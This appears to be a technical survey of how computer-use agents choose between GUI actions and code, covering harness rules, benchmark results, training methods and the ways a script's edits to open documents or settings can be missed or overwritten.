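So under three of the five rows, a script changes the saved file while Calc has the workbook open. The corrected price exists only in Calc's copy, so the script reads the old one and gets one order's total and one month's bar on the chart wrong. Calc can also erase the new column later by saving its own copy over the file.

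Under HCU's rule, the agent puts a formula in the first cell of the new column and fills it down inside Calc, so the calculation uses the corrected price. The agent therefore can't make this change with a script, which could have flagged prices typed as text along the way. But the table only governs where the agent makes changes, so a script can still read the file and count the bad rows once Calc has saved the workbook.

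The agent may not know whether a document is open, though. HCU can list the open windows, but the list may be incomplete if an application doesn't respond. Wang and colleagues instruct the agent to treat the status of a missing window as unknown rather than closed. An agent that doesn't see Calc in an incomplete list can't be sure that it is safe to edit the file.

If the user had closed the workbook before asking, HCU's agent would use the shell, as Claude Code and StateAct do, and the other rows would stay the same. Whether the workbook is open matters more here than the type of task or the speed of the tool, and only HCU's rule depends on it. For documents, it makes sense to check first whether the file is open, then use one of the other rules to choose among the remaining routes.

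### When the user names a program or a method

The user might have written, "In Calc, add a total column." It isn't obvious whether this rules out a Python script. In HCU's base policy, the general instructions that come with the skill, naming an application doesn't by itself exclude another way of getting the same result. Three things do bind the agent:

- a method that the user makes explicitly exclusive, such as "use only Calc's menus"
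- a method that is itself the point of the request, such as "show me how to do this with a pivot table"
- a requirement about what is visible at the end, such as "leave the chart on the screen"

This question hardly matters when the workbook is open, because HCU's agent would work in Calc anyway. It matters more when the workbook is closed, because the agent may then use a script even though the user named Calc, unless one of these conditions applies.

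Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, by contrast, include tasks that need specific application features in their GUI list. Their prompt for a judge model, which compares several attempts at a task, also favours attempts that use the software's built-in features, "not hacky methods". The prompt doesn't define "hacky", so a judge could reasonably apply the word to a Python script that edits a workbook, the approach Agent S3's own prompt recommends for data.

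A request that seems to specify a method sometimes specifies part of the result. A script can calculate monthly totals and write them in a grid, but a user who asked for a pivot table probably wants one they can rearrange. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet can show the same total whether the cell holds a formula or a fixed number. Only the formula will update when the user changes a quantity. Choosing a tool doesn't determine which one the user gets, because a script can write formulas and an agent working in Calc can type plain numbers.

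HCU's base policy also resolves a common ambiguity about scope by defining "default" and "preference" as the settings of the application or the user, unless the user limits them to one object. A rule like this would have indicated the correct scope in CoAct-1's failure with the hidden VS Code folders, although that user wrote "setting" rather than either of those words.

Under the policy, the agent should ask only for information that the user alone can supply and that affects scope, safety or an irreversible outside result. The choice between a script and a menu usually won't meet that test, so the agent has to choose for itself.

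### Passing the request on in the user's words

When Agent S3's GUI agent hands a full task to the code agent, it must pass on the original instruction "without rewording or modification". The prompt marks this as critical but gives no reason. The reason is probably that the code agent can't see the GUI agent's history. Suppose the user wrote, "Add a total column after Price and leave the other sheets alone." If the GUI agent shortens this to "add a total column", the code agent can't recover the rest.

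The GUI agent is also discouraged from rewording the task by the way it calls the code agent. For a full task, it passes no text, and the harness presumably supplies the user's instruction. The GUI agent writes an instruction only when it hands over a subtask. The prompt has no similar safeguard for subtasks, so that instruction can still omit a condition that applies to the whole task.

Verbatim wording preserves the user's conditions, but it leaves out anything the GUI agent has learned since the task began.

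Song and colleagues made the opposite choice. CoAct-1's Orchestrator has to give the Programmer a clear description of the environment and detailed instructions, which can include file paths and information about open windows. This supplies the missing context, but the Orchestrator can also introduce mistakes into the instructions. Sending both the user's exact words and a separate set of notes seems better than either approach alone, although neither paper tests it.

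A single agent can also lose the user's wording when, in a long session, the harness has to replace the agent's history with a summary to free up space. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt for these summaries. Under that prompt, the summary must include every user instruction word for word, including each "do not" and "must", because an agent that loses them drifts from the task.

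The builder's instructions about which tools a model has and which it should prefer can also lose their effect during a long session, according to Anthropic. Its guide suggests adding a short reminder after a tool result. One reminder is for a model that keeps sending single actions when it could send several together, and another is for a model that hasn't consulted a stronger "advisor" model for about 20 turns.

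Each reminder adds only a few tens of tokens. Anthropic describes the technique as experimental and gives no figures for its effect. Neither reminder is about choosing between clicking and code, but a rule about that choice could plausibly fade in the same way. For instance, a builder could repeat HCU's row on open documents whenever the agent is about to write to a spreadsheet.

### When to change tools after a failure

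Agent S3's prompt requires the GUI agent to finish the task with GUI actions if the code agent fails or its work doesn't pass the GUI agent's check. The prompt has no matching rule for cases where clicking fails and a script might work.

A separate model call reviews the agent's progress and can point out when the agent is repeating itself, but it isn't allowed to suggest a specific action, so it can't recommend trying code. The fallback rule treats a failed check as a failure of the code, even though the application may only be showing an old version of the file.

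In CoAct-1, the part of the system that failed usually tries again. If the Programmer has changed a file incorrectly, the Orchestrator tells it to fix the mistake. If an expected window or control doesn't appear, the GUI Operator makes a brief second attempt, for example by refocusing the window and clicking again. StateAct's rule for choosing the GUI is also a rule for switching, since the agent turns to the screen after failing to find a path through the data.

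Wang and colleagues tie the next step to the kind of failure. When an HCU desktop call fails, the result includes an error code and a note on whether any input was sent. Four cases show how much the right response can differ:

| What went wrong | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
| The call had an invalid argument | correct the call and stay with the same tool, since this doesn't mean that the control is missing |
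| The reference to a control is out of date | get a new reference |
| A targeted AX search misses a control that is visible on the screen | use the GUI for that control |
| The input may or may not have taken effect | inspect the current state before trying again, to avoid doing the same thing twice |

Only the third case calls for a different channel straight away. In every other case, after two attempts based on the same idea, with no new evidence, the agent has to change either the mechanism or the channel. If clicking the chart's legend through AX does nothing twice, the agent could try a menu command, which is a new mechanism in the same channel, or take a screenshot and click with the mouse. It shouldn't move the click by a few pixels, press Enter, add another wait or restart Calc in the hope that something changes.

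The words "without new evidence" mean that the agent has to consider what each attempt revealed as well as how many it has made. If the second attempt opens an unexpected dialog, that is new evidence, and a third attempt in the same channel may be reasonable.

Anthropic's guide describes a case where retrying is pointless. The operating system draws some drop-down menus outside the part of the browser that the agent can capture. The agent can't see these menus, so it appears to be bad at clicking. It should instead use the keyboard, run JavaScript or change the page's structure directly.

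Other failures aren't caused by the choice of tool. In another of Anthropic's examples, a Submit button doesn't work until someone ticks the box that accepts the terms, so switching from a mouse click to AX wouldn't help. The guide's sample summary prompt therefore has a section for errors and their fixes, so that the agent doesn't repeat a failed approach after the harness clears its history.

Models differ in how readily they switch. After a failed AX or GUI call in HCU, Grok 4.7 changed channel 33% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 25%, less often than GPT-5.4 but more often than Claude Opus 5.5. These runs used an earlier version of HCU, so they don't test the current wording. The rates also count only the next call, and staying with the same tool is often correct, for example after an invalid argument. Even so, Wang and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 5.5's very low rate to the model's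 own preference for retrying in the same channel, because it behaved similarly with CUA Driver, staying with that interface's tools after 100 of 105 errors.

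## Whether written guidance or training improves the choice

A rule about which tool to use helps only if the model follows it, and a model with strong habits may not. Developers can improve the written guidance or train the model to choose well with very little guidance. Tests of both approaches show gains, but a good part of each gain often comes from something other than better tool choice.

### What HCU's skill changed

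To test the HCU skill, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the 361 OSWorld tasks three times with the complete interface and three times without the skill. They then did the same without the GUI tool and, separately, without AX (the averages for these two tests appear above). Every version kept the base policy, so the agent without the skill still had some written guidance.

| Version | Average score | The three runs | Steps per task |
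| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete HCU | 65.59% | 66.16, 65.65, 64.95 | 28.60 |
| Without the skill | 64.00% | 62.84, 65.33, 63.83 | 33.47 |
| Without the GUI tool | 66.08% | 65.64, 64.70, 67.92 | 32.16 |
| Without AX | 62.79% | 63.53, 62.30, 62.55 | 33.28 |

The skill most clearly improved how the model wrote its calls. The interface rejected 17.37% of AX and GUI calls for malformed arguments without the skill, and 1.36% with it. The model got several such rejections in a row, trying one wrong form after another, in 44.69% of runs without the skill and 0.37% of runs with it.

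One kind of error, calls that failed during execution or at a built-in check, rose from 66 to 380. This is probably a good sign, because the skill led the model to add many more checks to its calls, and a failed check counts as an error.

The agent also took 14.55% fewer steps with the skill, where a step is one response from the model. It made about 2.3 malformed calls per task without the skill and 0.1 with it. If each malformed call used up a step, avoiding them accounts for roughly two of the five steps saved. The rest of the saving probably came from other instructions in the skill, such as putting several actions into one call.

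The runs took fewer steps, and time per task fell by about 9%, but cost fell by only about 2%. The model read roughly 14% more input per step, and part of that extra input must be the skill itself.

The score rose by 1.59 points with the skill, or about six tasks out of 361, but the runs overlapped. The best run without the skill (65.33%) beat the worst run with it (64.95%). The gain is about twice its standard error, which isn't enough to rule out chance with only three runs on each side. The evidence for AX is stronger, since the worst run with AX beat the best run without it by 1.4 points.

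The individual runs also show no measurable difference from removing the GUI tool, since all three scores with the complete interface fall within the range of the three without it. The AX tool can also return a screenshot, so an agent without the GUI tool may still be able to see the screen.

With the skill, the model chose the GUI for 22% of its desktop calls, down from 35%, but this doesn't show that the skill's routing rules improved its choice of tool. A model may turn to the mouse because its AX calls keep failing, so the drop could come entirely from better-formed AX calls. The counts also leave out the shell, so they don't show whether the skill moved any work to or from code.

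These runs, like the runs that produced the switching rates, used an earlier version of the skill. Wang and colleagues tested the later version only as part of a complete new release.

### Same instructions, different habits

Wang and colleagues gave four models the same tools and skill. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 ended up at opposite extremes, and the other two fell in between.

| Model | Desktop calls through AX | Score with HCU | Gain over CUA Driver |
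| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 65.59% | 3.29 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 74.71% | 6.81 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 67.57% | 12.90 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 71.62% | 2.94 points |

Each model ran in a different harness, and Claude ran at a low reasoning setting, so the models' own tendencies may not explain the whole difference. Still, a range from 6% to 80% under the same skill suggests that the skill's text had limited influence on the choice.

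It also isn't clear that more AX use is better. Claude used AX the least and still scored six points higher than GPT-5.4. It made up for some of the extra clicking by grouping its actions: 58% of its calls that acted on the desktop contained two or more actions, compared with 11% to 21% for the other models.

Most of Gemini's large gain with HCU came from tasks where it had run out of steps with CUA Driver. It hit the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver and on 93 with HCU.

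In another experiment, both models tested scored higher with the action names they normally use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models use slightly different names for the same mouse and keyboard actions, and HCU uses the GPT-style names by default. When Wang and colleagues switched to Claude-style names and changed nothing else, GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.03 points and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 0.82.

With the GPT-style names, Claude kept calling a "triple click" action that didn't exist in that set. Switching to the Claude-style names cut its rate of naming errors by about half, while GPT-5.4's rate roughly quadrupled. Each model had only two runs with the Claude-style names, and Claude's gain is too small to mean much. But for GPT-5.4, renaming the actions changed the score more than the skill did.

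The best sign that instructions might shift work between code and the desktop comes from the released version of HCU. Wang and colleagues compared it with the earlier version on 360 OSWorld tasks, again with GPT-5.4.

| Per task | Earlier version | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 65.77% | 70.13% |
| Shell commands | 15.11 | 8.52 |
| Desktop calls | 9.83 | 13.10 |
| Steps | 28.45 | 24.92 |

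The shell's share of tool calls fell from 61% to 39%, and cost fell by about 20%. Wang and colleagues link the shift to the release's instruction to send all desktop input through HCU's own tools.

However, the release also revised the skill, doubled the number of actions allowed in one call, and added a zoom function, text selection, new ways to wait for a window and reports of what each action had changed. Any of these could have led the model to use the desktop tools more, or raised the score without affecting the choice. The 4.36-point gain is well outside the spread of the three earlier runs, so something in the release helped, but the comparison doesn't show which changes were responsible.

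### Adding code without any training

Yang and colleagues argue in *OS-Helix* that a model has to learn through training when to click and when to run code. Their first evidence comes from giving a code tool to models they hadn't trained to use one alongside the GUI. The two Qwen3.5 results on OSWorld described earlier come from this test, but the full set of results is more mixed.

| Model | Benchmark | GUI only | With a code tool |
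| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | OSWorld | 34.17% | 32.68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OSWorld | 39.08% | 42.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | OSWorld | 46.61% | 46.50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld | 39.20% | 42.84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | WindowsAgentArena | 40.82% | 56.41% |

Yang and colleagues base their argument on the first row, where the score fell from about 34% to about 32%, or by roughly five tasks. One other model's score stayed level, and two gained more than three points. On Windows, the model that had gained nothing on OSWorld gained almost 16 points without any training.

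The average in the first row also combines larger changes in opposite directions. With the code tool, the model did better on operating-system tasks (41.67% to 50.00%) and slightly better on office tasks and tasks that span several applications. Its score on browser, mail and video tasks fell from 51.23% to 39.31%. CoAct-1's Programmer was also weakest on this group when it worked alone. The code tool therefore seems to have hurt this model mainly where code is least useful, which fits the idea that the model was choosing badly.

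The test gives little evidence about written guidance, because the models had almost none. The system prompt for OSWorld contains a note that the agent can use both the GUI and code, and an instruction to finish in as few steps as possible. It has nothing like Agent S3's lists or HCU's table. A model that misuses a code tool under that prompt might do better with a few lines on when to use it, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

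### Training on runs that mix clicks and code

For training, Yang and colleagues needed many examples of an agent using both tools well. They set up desktops with real files open in real applications, and had one AI agent look around each desktop and propose a task. A second agent wrote a check that depended only on the final result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks with both a mouse and a Bash tool.

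The team kept only successful runs, which gave about 31,000 training examples. They added 40,000 general examples on subjects such as coding and mathematics, then trained the Qwen3.5 models to reproduce the combined set, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The 27B model's score on OSWorld rose from 46.50% to 62.75%, and the 35B-A3B model's rose from 42.84% to 57.27%.

A gain of 16 points is much larger than random variation would explain. But training a model to copy a stronger model's successful runs can improve every part of its performance, including reading screens, planning and stopping at the right time. Two further tests help separate the effect of better tool choice from these other improvements.

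The trained 27B model scored 62.75% with the code tool and 52.13% when the tool was taken away. Before training, the tool had made no difference to this model's score, so training clearly taught it to use code effectively. The 10.62-point gap may overstate the benefit, though, because a model that has learned to use code is at a disadvantage without it. A model trained only to click might have scored higher than 52.13%.

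In the second, more direct test, Yang and colleagues trained two copies of the 27B model on 10,000 examples each. One set contained only GUI actions and the other mixed GUI actions with code. Both copies could run code during the test.

| Training examples | Success on OSWorld | Share of actions that ran code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.50% | not given |
| 10,000, GUI only | 57.56% | 11.7% |
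| 10,000, GUI and code | 60.61% | 37.1% |

The GUI-only examples added 11.06 points over the untrained model, and the mixed examples added 3.05 points over that. So nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from examples that contained no code and couldn't have taught the model when to use it.

Even the 3.05-point difference calls for some caution, because it amounts to about 11 tasks and the comparison has only one result on each side. In the test that removed the code tool, the team also reports 42.59% for the untrained model without code, four points below the 46.61% in the main results.

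The model's training seems to carry over to unfamiliar programs. Removing every training example from the nine application areas that OSWorld covers cut the desktop examples from about 31,000 to 17,000, but lowered the score only from 62.75% to 62.31%.

The training carried over less well to another operating system. On WindowsAgentArena, the trained 27B model scored 57.95%, only 1.54 points more than the untrained model with a code tool. The Windows prompt included an explicit instruction to write only Python and treat Bash as unavailable. Yang and colleagues read through the failures and found that the model often had the right plan but still mixed Bash-like commands into its code. All of its training examples came from Ubuntu, where Bash works, and the habit it learned there overrode the written instruction.

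### Why reinforcement learning drifted towards code

After fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues trained the 27B model further with reinforcement learning. The model tries each task eight times, and a script scores the results. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The team first trained the model with a standard method, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization). Its success rate fell from 62.75% to 60.47%, while the share of actions that ran code rose from 27.9% to 40.0%. The team attributes this to the way GSPO averages over text of different lengths.

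GSPO needs a measure of how far an update has moved the model away from the version that made the attempts. It takes a recorded stretch of an attempt with $K$ actions, where action $k$ is $n_k$ tokens long and the total is $N$. For each action, it averages how much more likely the new model makes each token:

$$\bar{\delta}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t \in k} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

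Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability that a version of the model gives to token $y_t$, in view of everything before it. If $\bar{\delta}_k$ is zero, the update hasn't changed that action's average. GSPO then combines the actions into a single ratio $w$. Yang and colleagues' replacement, step-balanced GSPO, changes only the weights:

$$w_{\text{GSPO}} = \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar{\delta}_k\right), \qquad w_{\text{balanced}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{\delta}_k\right)$$

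GSPO weights each action in proportion to its length, while the balanced version weights all actions equally. Suppose a stretch contains one code action of 300 tokens and four clicks of 20 tokens each. Under GSPO, the code action gets 300/380 of the weight, or 79%, and each click gets about 5%. Under the balanced version, each of the five actions gets 20%.

When an attempt succeeds, the weights determine how much each action contributes to the update, so under GSPO most of the reinforcement goes to the script. They also affect when reinforcement stops, which happens once $w$ passes 1.28. If an update has raised $\bar{\delta}$ for the script to 0.4 and left the clicks unchanged, GSPO's ratio is $\exp(0.79 \times 0.4)$, or 1.37. The whole stretch then stops contributing, including the four clicks, which the model has not yet learned anything from. The balanced ratio is 1.08, so learning continues.

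This explains why long scripts dominate the update, but it explains less fully why the model chose code more often. A model makes that choice in the first few tokens of an action, and under GSPO those tokens count the same whether they begin a script or a click. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe length as one source of the drift.

The balanced formula, however, weights those first tokens differently. In the example, each token of a click has a weight of 1/100 and each token of the script has a weight of 1/1,500, so a successful attempt reinforces the decision to click 15 times as strongly as the decision to run code. This may be part of the reason code use stayed low, and it could be a drawback for a model that still had to learn to use code more.

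The results favour the balanced version by a clear margin:

| Stage of training (27B model) | Success on OSWorld | Share of actions that ran code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.75% | 27.9% |
| Then standard GSPO | 60.47% | 40.0% |
| Then step-balanced GSPO | 66.44% | 26.1% |

Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same tasks and rewards. The gain of 3.69 points over fine-tuning has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8 points. That interval accounts for the choice of test tasks, but not for how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

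Using less code doesn't by itself improve results. The copy trained on GUI-only examples used code for 11.7% of its actions and scored lower than any model in this table. The best model used code about as often as the fine-tuned one but succeeded more often, which suggests that its improvement came from something other than how often it picked each tool. It scored 23 points higher on tasks in GIMP and VS Code, but about three points lower on office tasks.

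Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 46.50% to 48.20%. A model that rarely uses code well in its own attempts has few successes with code to learn from.

### Rewarding the right choice

Step-balanced GSPO rewards only the final result. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for the choice of tool. Much like UltraCUA, its agent chooses between GUI actions and fixed functions and doesn't write free-form code, so the results apply to hybrid agents in the narrower sense.

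They tested it on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with more than 150 such functions, and first checked how other models coped with them.

| Model | GUI only | With functions | Source of the GUI-only score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 28.2% | the team's own run |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% | the team's own run |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.7% | 43.5% | a run released by OSWorld |
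| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% | a run released by OSWorld |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 48.4% | a run released by OSWorld |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% | the team's own run |

All five existing models did worse with the functions, compared with a single fall in *OS-Helix*, but this evidence is weaker than the count implies because the three largest drops compare the team's own runs with runs from a different setup. Some of the difference may come from the prompts or the harness. In the two comparisons where the team ran both conditions itself, the drops were 0.8 and 3.0 points.

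The models also failed in different ways. On tasks where the functions help, the small Qwen model almost never called one, even when it succeeded, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 4.3 calls per successful run and 5.4 per failed run. Claude also made about three calls per task on tasks that didn't need the functions. Telling the models to use functions more often might help Qwen but would probably make Claude worse.

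To train ToolCUA, Hu and colleagues took 10,000 recorded GUI runs and used a model to make up functions that could replace parts of them. They replaced some of the clicks with calls to these functions. Where a run kept its clicks, they removed the matching function from the list of available functions, so the training data also included cases where ToolCUA had to fall back on the GUI.

Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

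$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{success}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and either calls a function on a task where functions help or calls none on a task where they don't. Otherwise it is 0. To label the tasks, the team compared a strong model's success with and without the functions. People then checked the labels, and in a sample they agreed with 91.7% of the "functions help" labels and 80.0% of the others.

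$R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for a successful attempt that takes fewer steps than its group's average. If the average is 20 steps, for example, a 15-step success gets 1.25 and a 25-step success gets 0.61.

Without these two extra terms, accuracy was about seven points lower after 20 rounds of training. Without the examples that mix clicks and functions, the model hardly called any functions for most of its training, even though it was rewarded for doing so. This agrees with the *OS-Helix* result that reinforcement learning needs good examples to start from.

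ToolCUA gained 3.9 points from having the functions and took 14.9 steps per task instead of 19.4. Part of this gain carried over to Windows, which it had never trained on. On 107 WindowsAgentArena tasks, the functions raised its score from 37.7% to 40.5% but lowered its base model's score from 28.0% to 26.8%.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version on GUI actions alone, which reached 42.05%, close to the 42.9% that ToolCUA scores when it has no functions to call. So mixed training hardly changed how well the model clicks, and most of its advantage came from calling functions.

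ToolCUA still doesn't call functions very often. On tasks where functions help, it succeeded 45.80% of the time but scored only 15.13% on the benchmark's measure of appropriate tool use. That measure appears to count only successful runs, which would mean about two-thirds of the successes involved no function. When ToolCUA failed one of these tasks, it had made an average of 0.12 function calls, so it usually hadn't tried any. The reward may be part of the reason, because one call is enough to earn all of $R_{\text{tool}}$ and a success by clicking still earns most of the total.

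### Changing the harness and leaving the model alone

The remaining option is to automate improving the instructions. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 study an agent's failures and edit its harness, including the prompts, without changing the agent's own model. For four of the six models they tested, they started from Agent S3, with its two lists of task types.

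The system ran each task three times, looked for failures that recurred across tasks, proposed a change, and predicted how the agent would then behave. It kept the change only if the agent behaved as predicted and scores rose on at least one of two sets of 80 tasks and fell on neither. The other 201 OSWorld tasks served as a final test.

| Model, starting from Agent S3 | Test score before | Test score after | Inefficient runs on 80 tasks |
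| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.79% | 34.84% | 33 to 19 tasks |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.02% | 53.18% | 36 to 17 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.42% | 72.63% | 11 to 4 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 56.35% | 61.86% | 27 to 10 tasks |

The last column counts tasks where the agent took a slow route although a faster one was available, which is close to a direct measure of poor tool choice. The count fell for all four models, and each model's final harness included a change that Yang and colleagues call "code routing", which broadly means sending bulk or repetitive work through a shorter route. Code routing didn't appear for the two OpenCUA models, which started from a different harness and kept their own click-based actions. Those models also gained the least, at 1.49 and 2.93 points.

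So the automatic edits changed how the agent chooses between clicking and code. It is less certain that they did so by rewording Agent S3's lists. The paper's summaries of the final harnesses list mechanisms, such as "application-aware code routing" for the larger Qwen model, but don't show the wording before and after the edits. Such a mechanism could be a new paragraph in the prompt or program code that steers the agent regardless of the prompt.

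Text was sometimes not enough for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It tended to repeat an action that had no effect, even after the harness reported this, so the final harness rejects the repeated action. The same harnesses also gained better checks on saving files and on deciding when a task is finished, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to code routing.

One model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, has been tested with both fine-tuning and a revised harness. After fine-tuning on the *OS-Helix* examples, it scored 50.56% on the full OSWorld set with a limit of 50 steps. With the GUI-HARVEST harness and no training, it scored 51.52% under the same limit. The two setups aren't equivalent, because the harness uses a second model to locate what to click, and its changes were developed on 160 of the 361 tasks. Neither team combined the two, so it isn't known whether a trained model would gain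 as much from a better harness.

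## How code changes go unseen or get overwritten in an open application

A model that has learned when to run code can still lose the changes its code makes, usually because the same document exists in two copies. When someone opens a workbook in Calc, the program reads the file from disk into memory, then displays and edits that copy. A script normally edits the file on disk instead, for example through openpyxl, a Python library for reading and writing Excel workbooks. Until someone saves the document or reopens the file, the two copies can differ with no sign on the screen.

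### One cell in two places

Suppose a cell holds a price of 100 and the user wants it raised by 20%. The agent changes the price with a script and then makes the column heading bold in Calc.

| Step | Calc's copy, shown on the screen | File on disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent opens the workbook in Calc | 100 | 100 |
| 2. A script writes the new price to the file | 100 | 120 |
| 3. The agent makes the heading bold in Calc | 100 | 120 |
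| 4. The agent saves from Calc | 100 | 100 |

After step 2, the script can read the file back and print 120, while a screenshot shows 100. Both are accurate. Step 4 then overwrites the new price, because Calc saves the whole document, not only the bold heading. The file and the open document now both contain 100, so comparing them no longer reveals a problem, and 120 appears only in the script's output.

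Step 3 matters because Calc normally has nothing to save until its own copy has changed. If the agent had only looked at the sheet, the file would have kept the new price. Similarly, in the workbook with 4,000 orders, if a script fills the whole discount column and the agent then makes a small change to the chart's legend in Calc, saving that change removes the column.

Applications have some protection against conflicting changes to an open file. LibreOffice puts a small lock file next to a document it has open, and a second copy of LibreOffice that finds the lock shows a warning. But a Python library doesn't check for the lock, and on Linux, where OSWorld runs, nothing else stops it from writing. Excel on Windows normally keeps other programs from writing to a workbook it has open, so the script would fail there with an error the agent can see. LibreOffice can also detect, when it saves,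 that the file on disk has changed since it was opened. It then prompts for confirmation, but an agent that has just decided to save may well confirm and overwrite the script's changes.

There is little evidence on how often agents overwrite their own code changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected 35 tasks where their judge model had picked an Agent S3 run that OSWorld's script marked as failed. They agreed that 12 of these runs had failed, and traced 4 of the failures to the handoff between code and GUI, including cases where GUI actions overwrote the code agent's changes. The sample included only runs that the judge preferred, so it can't be used to estimate how often Agent S3 has these problems in general.

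### When the user's edit is the newer one

A script can also miss changes the user hasn't saved, as with the corrected price in the earlier example. If the user changes the price from 100 to 130 in Calc but doesn't save it, a script that adds 20% will read 100 from the disk and write 120 instead of the 156 the user wanted.

This case is worse than the first because neither copy is right. Saving from Calc leaves 130, which lacks the increase, and discarding Calc's copy leaves 120, which lacks the correction. To get 156, the agent has to notice that the script started from an old value and redo the calculation with 130.

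The script can't detect this by checking its own work, because it read the file and did the arithmetic correctly, and the file now contains 120 as intended. The evidence that 100 was out of date exists only in Calc.

### Closing the application before or after the edit

Agent S3's remedy is to tell its GUI agent to close and reopen the entire application after the code agent changes a file, because reloading the file is "insufficient". The code agent's prompt mentions only closing and reopening files.

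This works when Calc has no unsaved changes. Calc closes without a question, drops its old copy, and shows 120 when it opens the file again. If there are unsaved changes, however, Calc asks whether to save them, and Agent S3's prompt has no rule for answering. With the user's correction to 130 still unsaved, the outcome depends on the answer:

| Order of steps | Final price | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
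| Run the script, close Calc, choose "Save" | 130 | the increase |
| Run the script, close Calc, choose "Don't Save" | 120 | the user's correction |
| Save and close in Calc, run the script, reopen | 156 | nothing |

Choosing "Save" here overwrites the change that the agent closed Calc to see. An agent could easily make this mistake, because saving is usually the cautious choice. Closing the entire application also closes any other documents open in it, and each may bring up the same save prompt.

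Wang and colleagues try to avoid the second copy. Under HCU's rule for open documents, the agent makes the change in Calc itself, so Calc calculates from 130 and there is no other version to conflict with it. The last row of the table shows HCU's fallback for a property that Calc can't reach. Before reopening the edited file, the agent also checks that it can still be read.

The fallback has a small gap because it lets the agent confirm that there are no unsaved changes instead of saving and closing the document. If the document stays open, anyone who changes and saves it in Calc before the agent reopens it will overwrite the script's work, as in the first timeline, so closing it every time is safer.

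Saving first can also cause problems. The user may have left the document unsaved on purpose, perhaps to try out some prices before deciding. Saving writes those trial prices over the original ones, and closing the document usually clears the undo history that could have restored them. If the agent can't tell whether the user wants to keep the edits, it has good reason to ask.

Neither paper tests its rule separately. The argument for saving first is based on how applications write files. It holds whenever the open document has unsaved changes; otherwise, the order makes no difference.

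### Settings that change back

Many programs also read their settings into memory when they start. If a script turns on automatic saving in the configuration file while such a program is running, the program will continue with automatic saving off. If the program later writes all its settings to the file, perhaps when it exits, it will overwrite the script's change with the old value.

Unlike in the workbook case, this happens without anyone pressing Save. The agent may check the configuration file, find the new value, and report success. The user closes the program that evening and finds the old value back the next morning.

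Agent S3's remedy of closing a program after editing its settings file can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, because the program may write its old settings back as it closes. No prompt appears on the screen, so the agent has no chance to refuse.

HCU's rule avoids this by sending the agent to the settings dialog unless the application is closed or rereads its configuration file. The editor VS Code, for example, picks up changes to its settings file while it is running, so a script can safely edit that file with VS Code open.

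A change made in the interface can also be slow to take effect. According to the instructions for Agent S3's judge, changes to Chrome's settings apply only after the agent closes the settings tab. A script that reads the browser's preferences before then might find the old value and lead the agent to repeat the change.

### A browser the user isn't using

Code can also act in the wrong browser session. Suppose a user who is signed in to a shop asks the agent to add another item to the basket. A script could request the page directly over the web or start a new browser with an empty profile. Neither has the cookies that identify the user, so the shop treats the script as a new visitor. The script may reach a login page, or it may add the item to a separate basket that the user never sees.

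For work in a user's open browser, Wang and colleagues instruct the agent in their skill not to "rebuild a site with shell HTTP requests" and not to start another browser or profile, because changes made there won't appear in the user's session. A script can still help if it works through the open browser's debugging port.

Having the script sign in to the user's account separately solves only part of the problem. The shop's server may record the new item, but the open tab can keep showing the old basket until it reloads. The half-filled form exists only in that tab, so the script can't read it, and reloading the page may clear it.

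### What the edit itself can remove

Closing the document before running the script prevents a conflict between the open copy and the file on disk, but the script can still damage the file. For example, openpyxl loads only the parts of a workbook it supports, and when the script saves its changes, openpyxl writes a new file without the rest.

The documentation for version 2.5, openpyxl's *Simple usage*, contains a warning that existing images and charts "will be lost" if a script opens a workbook and saves it under the same name. That version is old, and charts seem to survive at least partly in later ones, but users have reported other losses to the project:

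- Kubo, in *The shapes in the loaded workbook are all removed after save*, used version 3.0.3 to load a workbook and save it without editing anything. All the drawn shapes disappeared. Another user's report, *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving*, adds that any text inside the shapes goes with them.
- Helfer, in *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, lists changed chart colours, missing axis labels, lost colouring of single words within a cell, and formulas that had turned into plain values.
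- Pinnow, in *Title of existing charts get broken*, changed one cell on the first sheet of a workbook. The charts lost their titles, including one on the second sheet, which the script hadn't touched.

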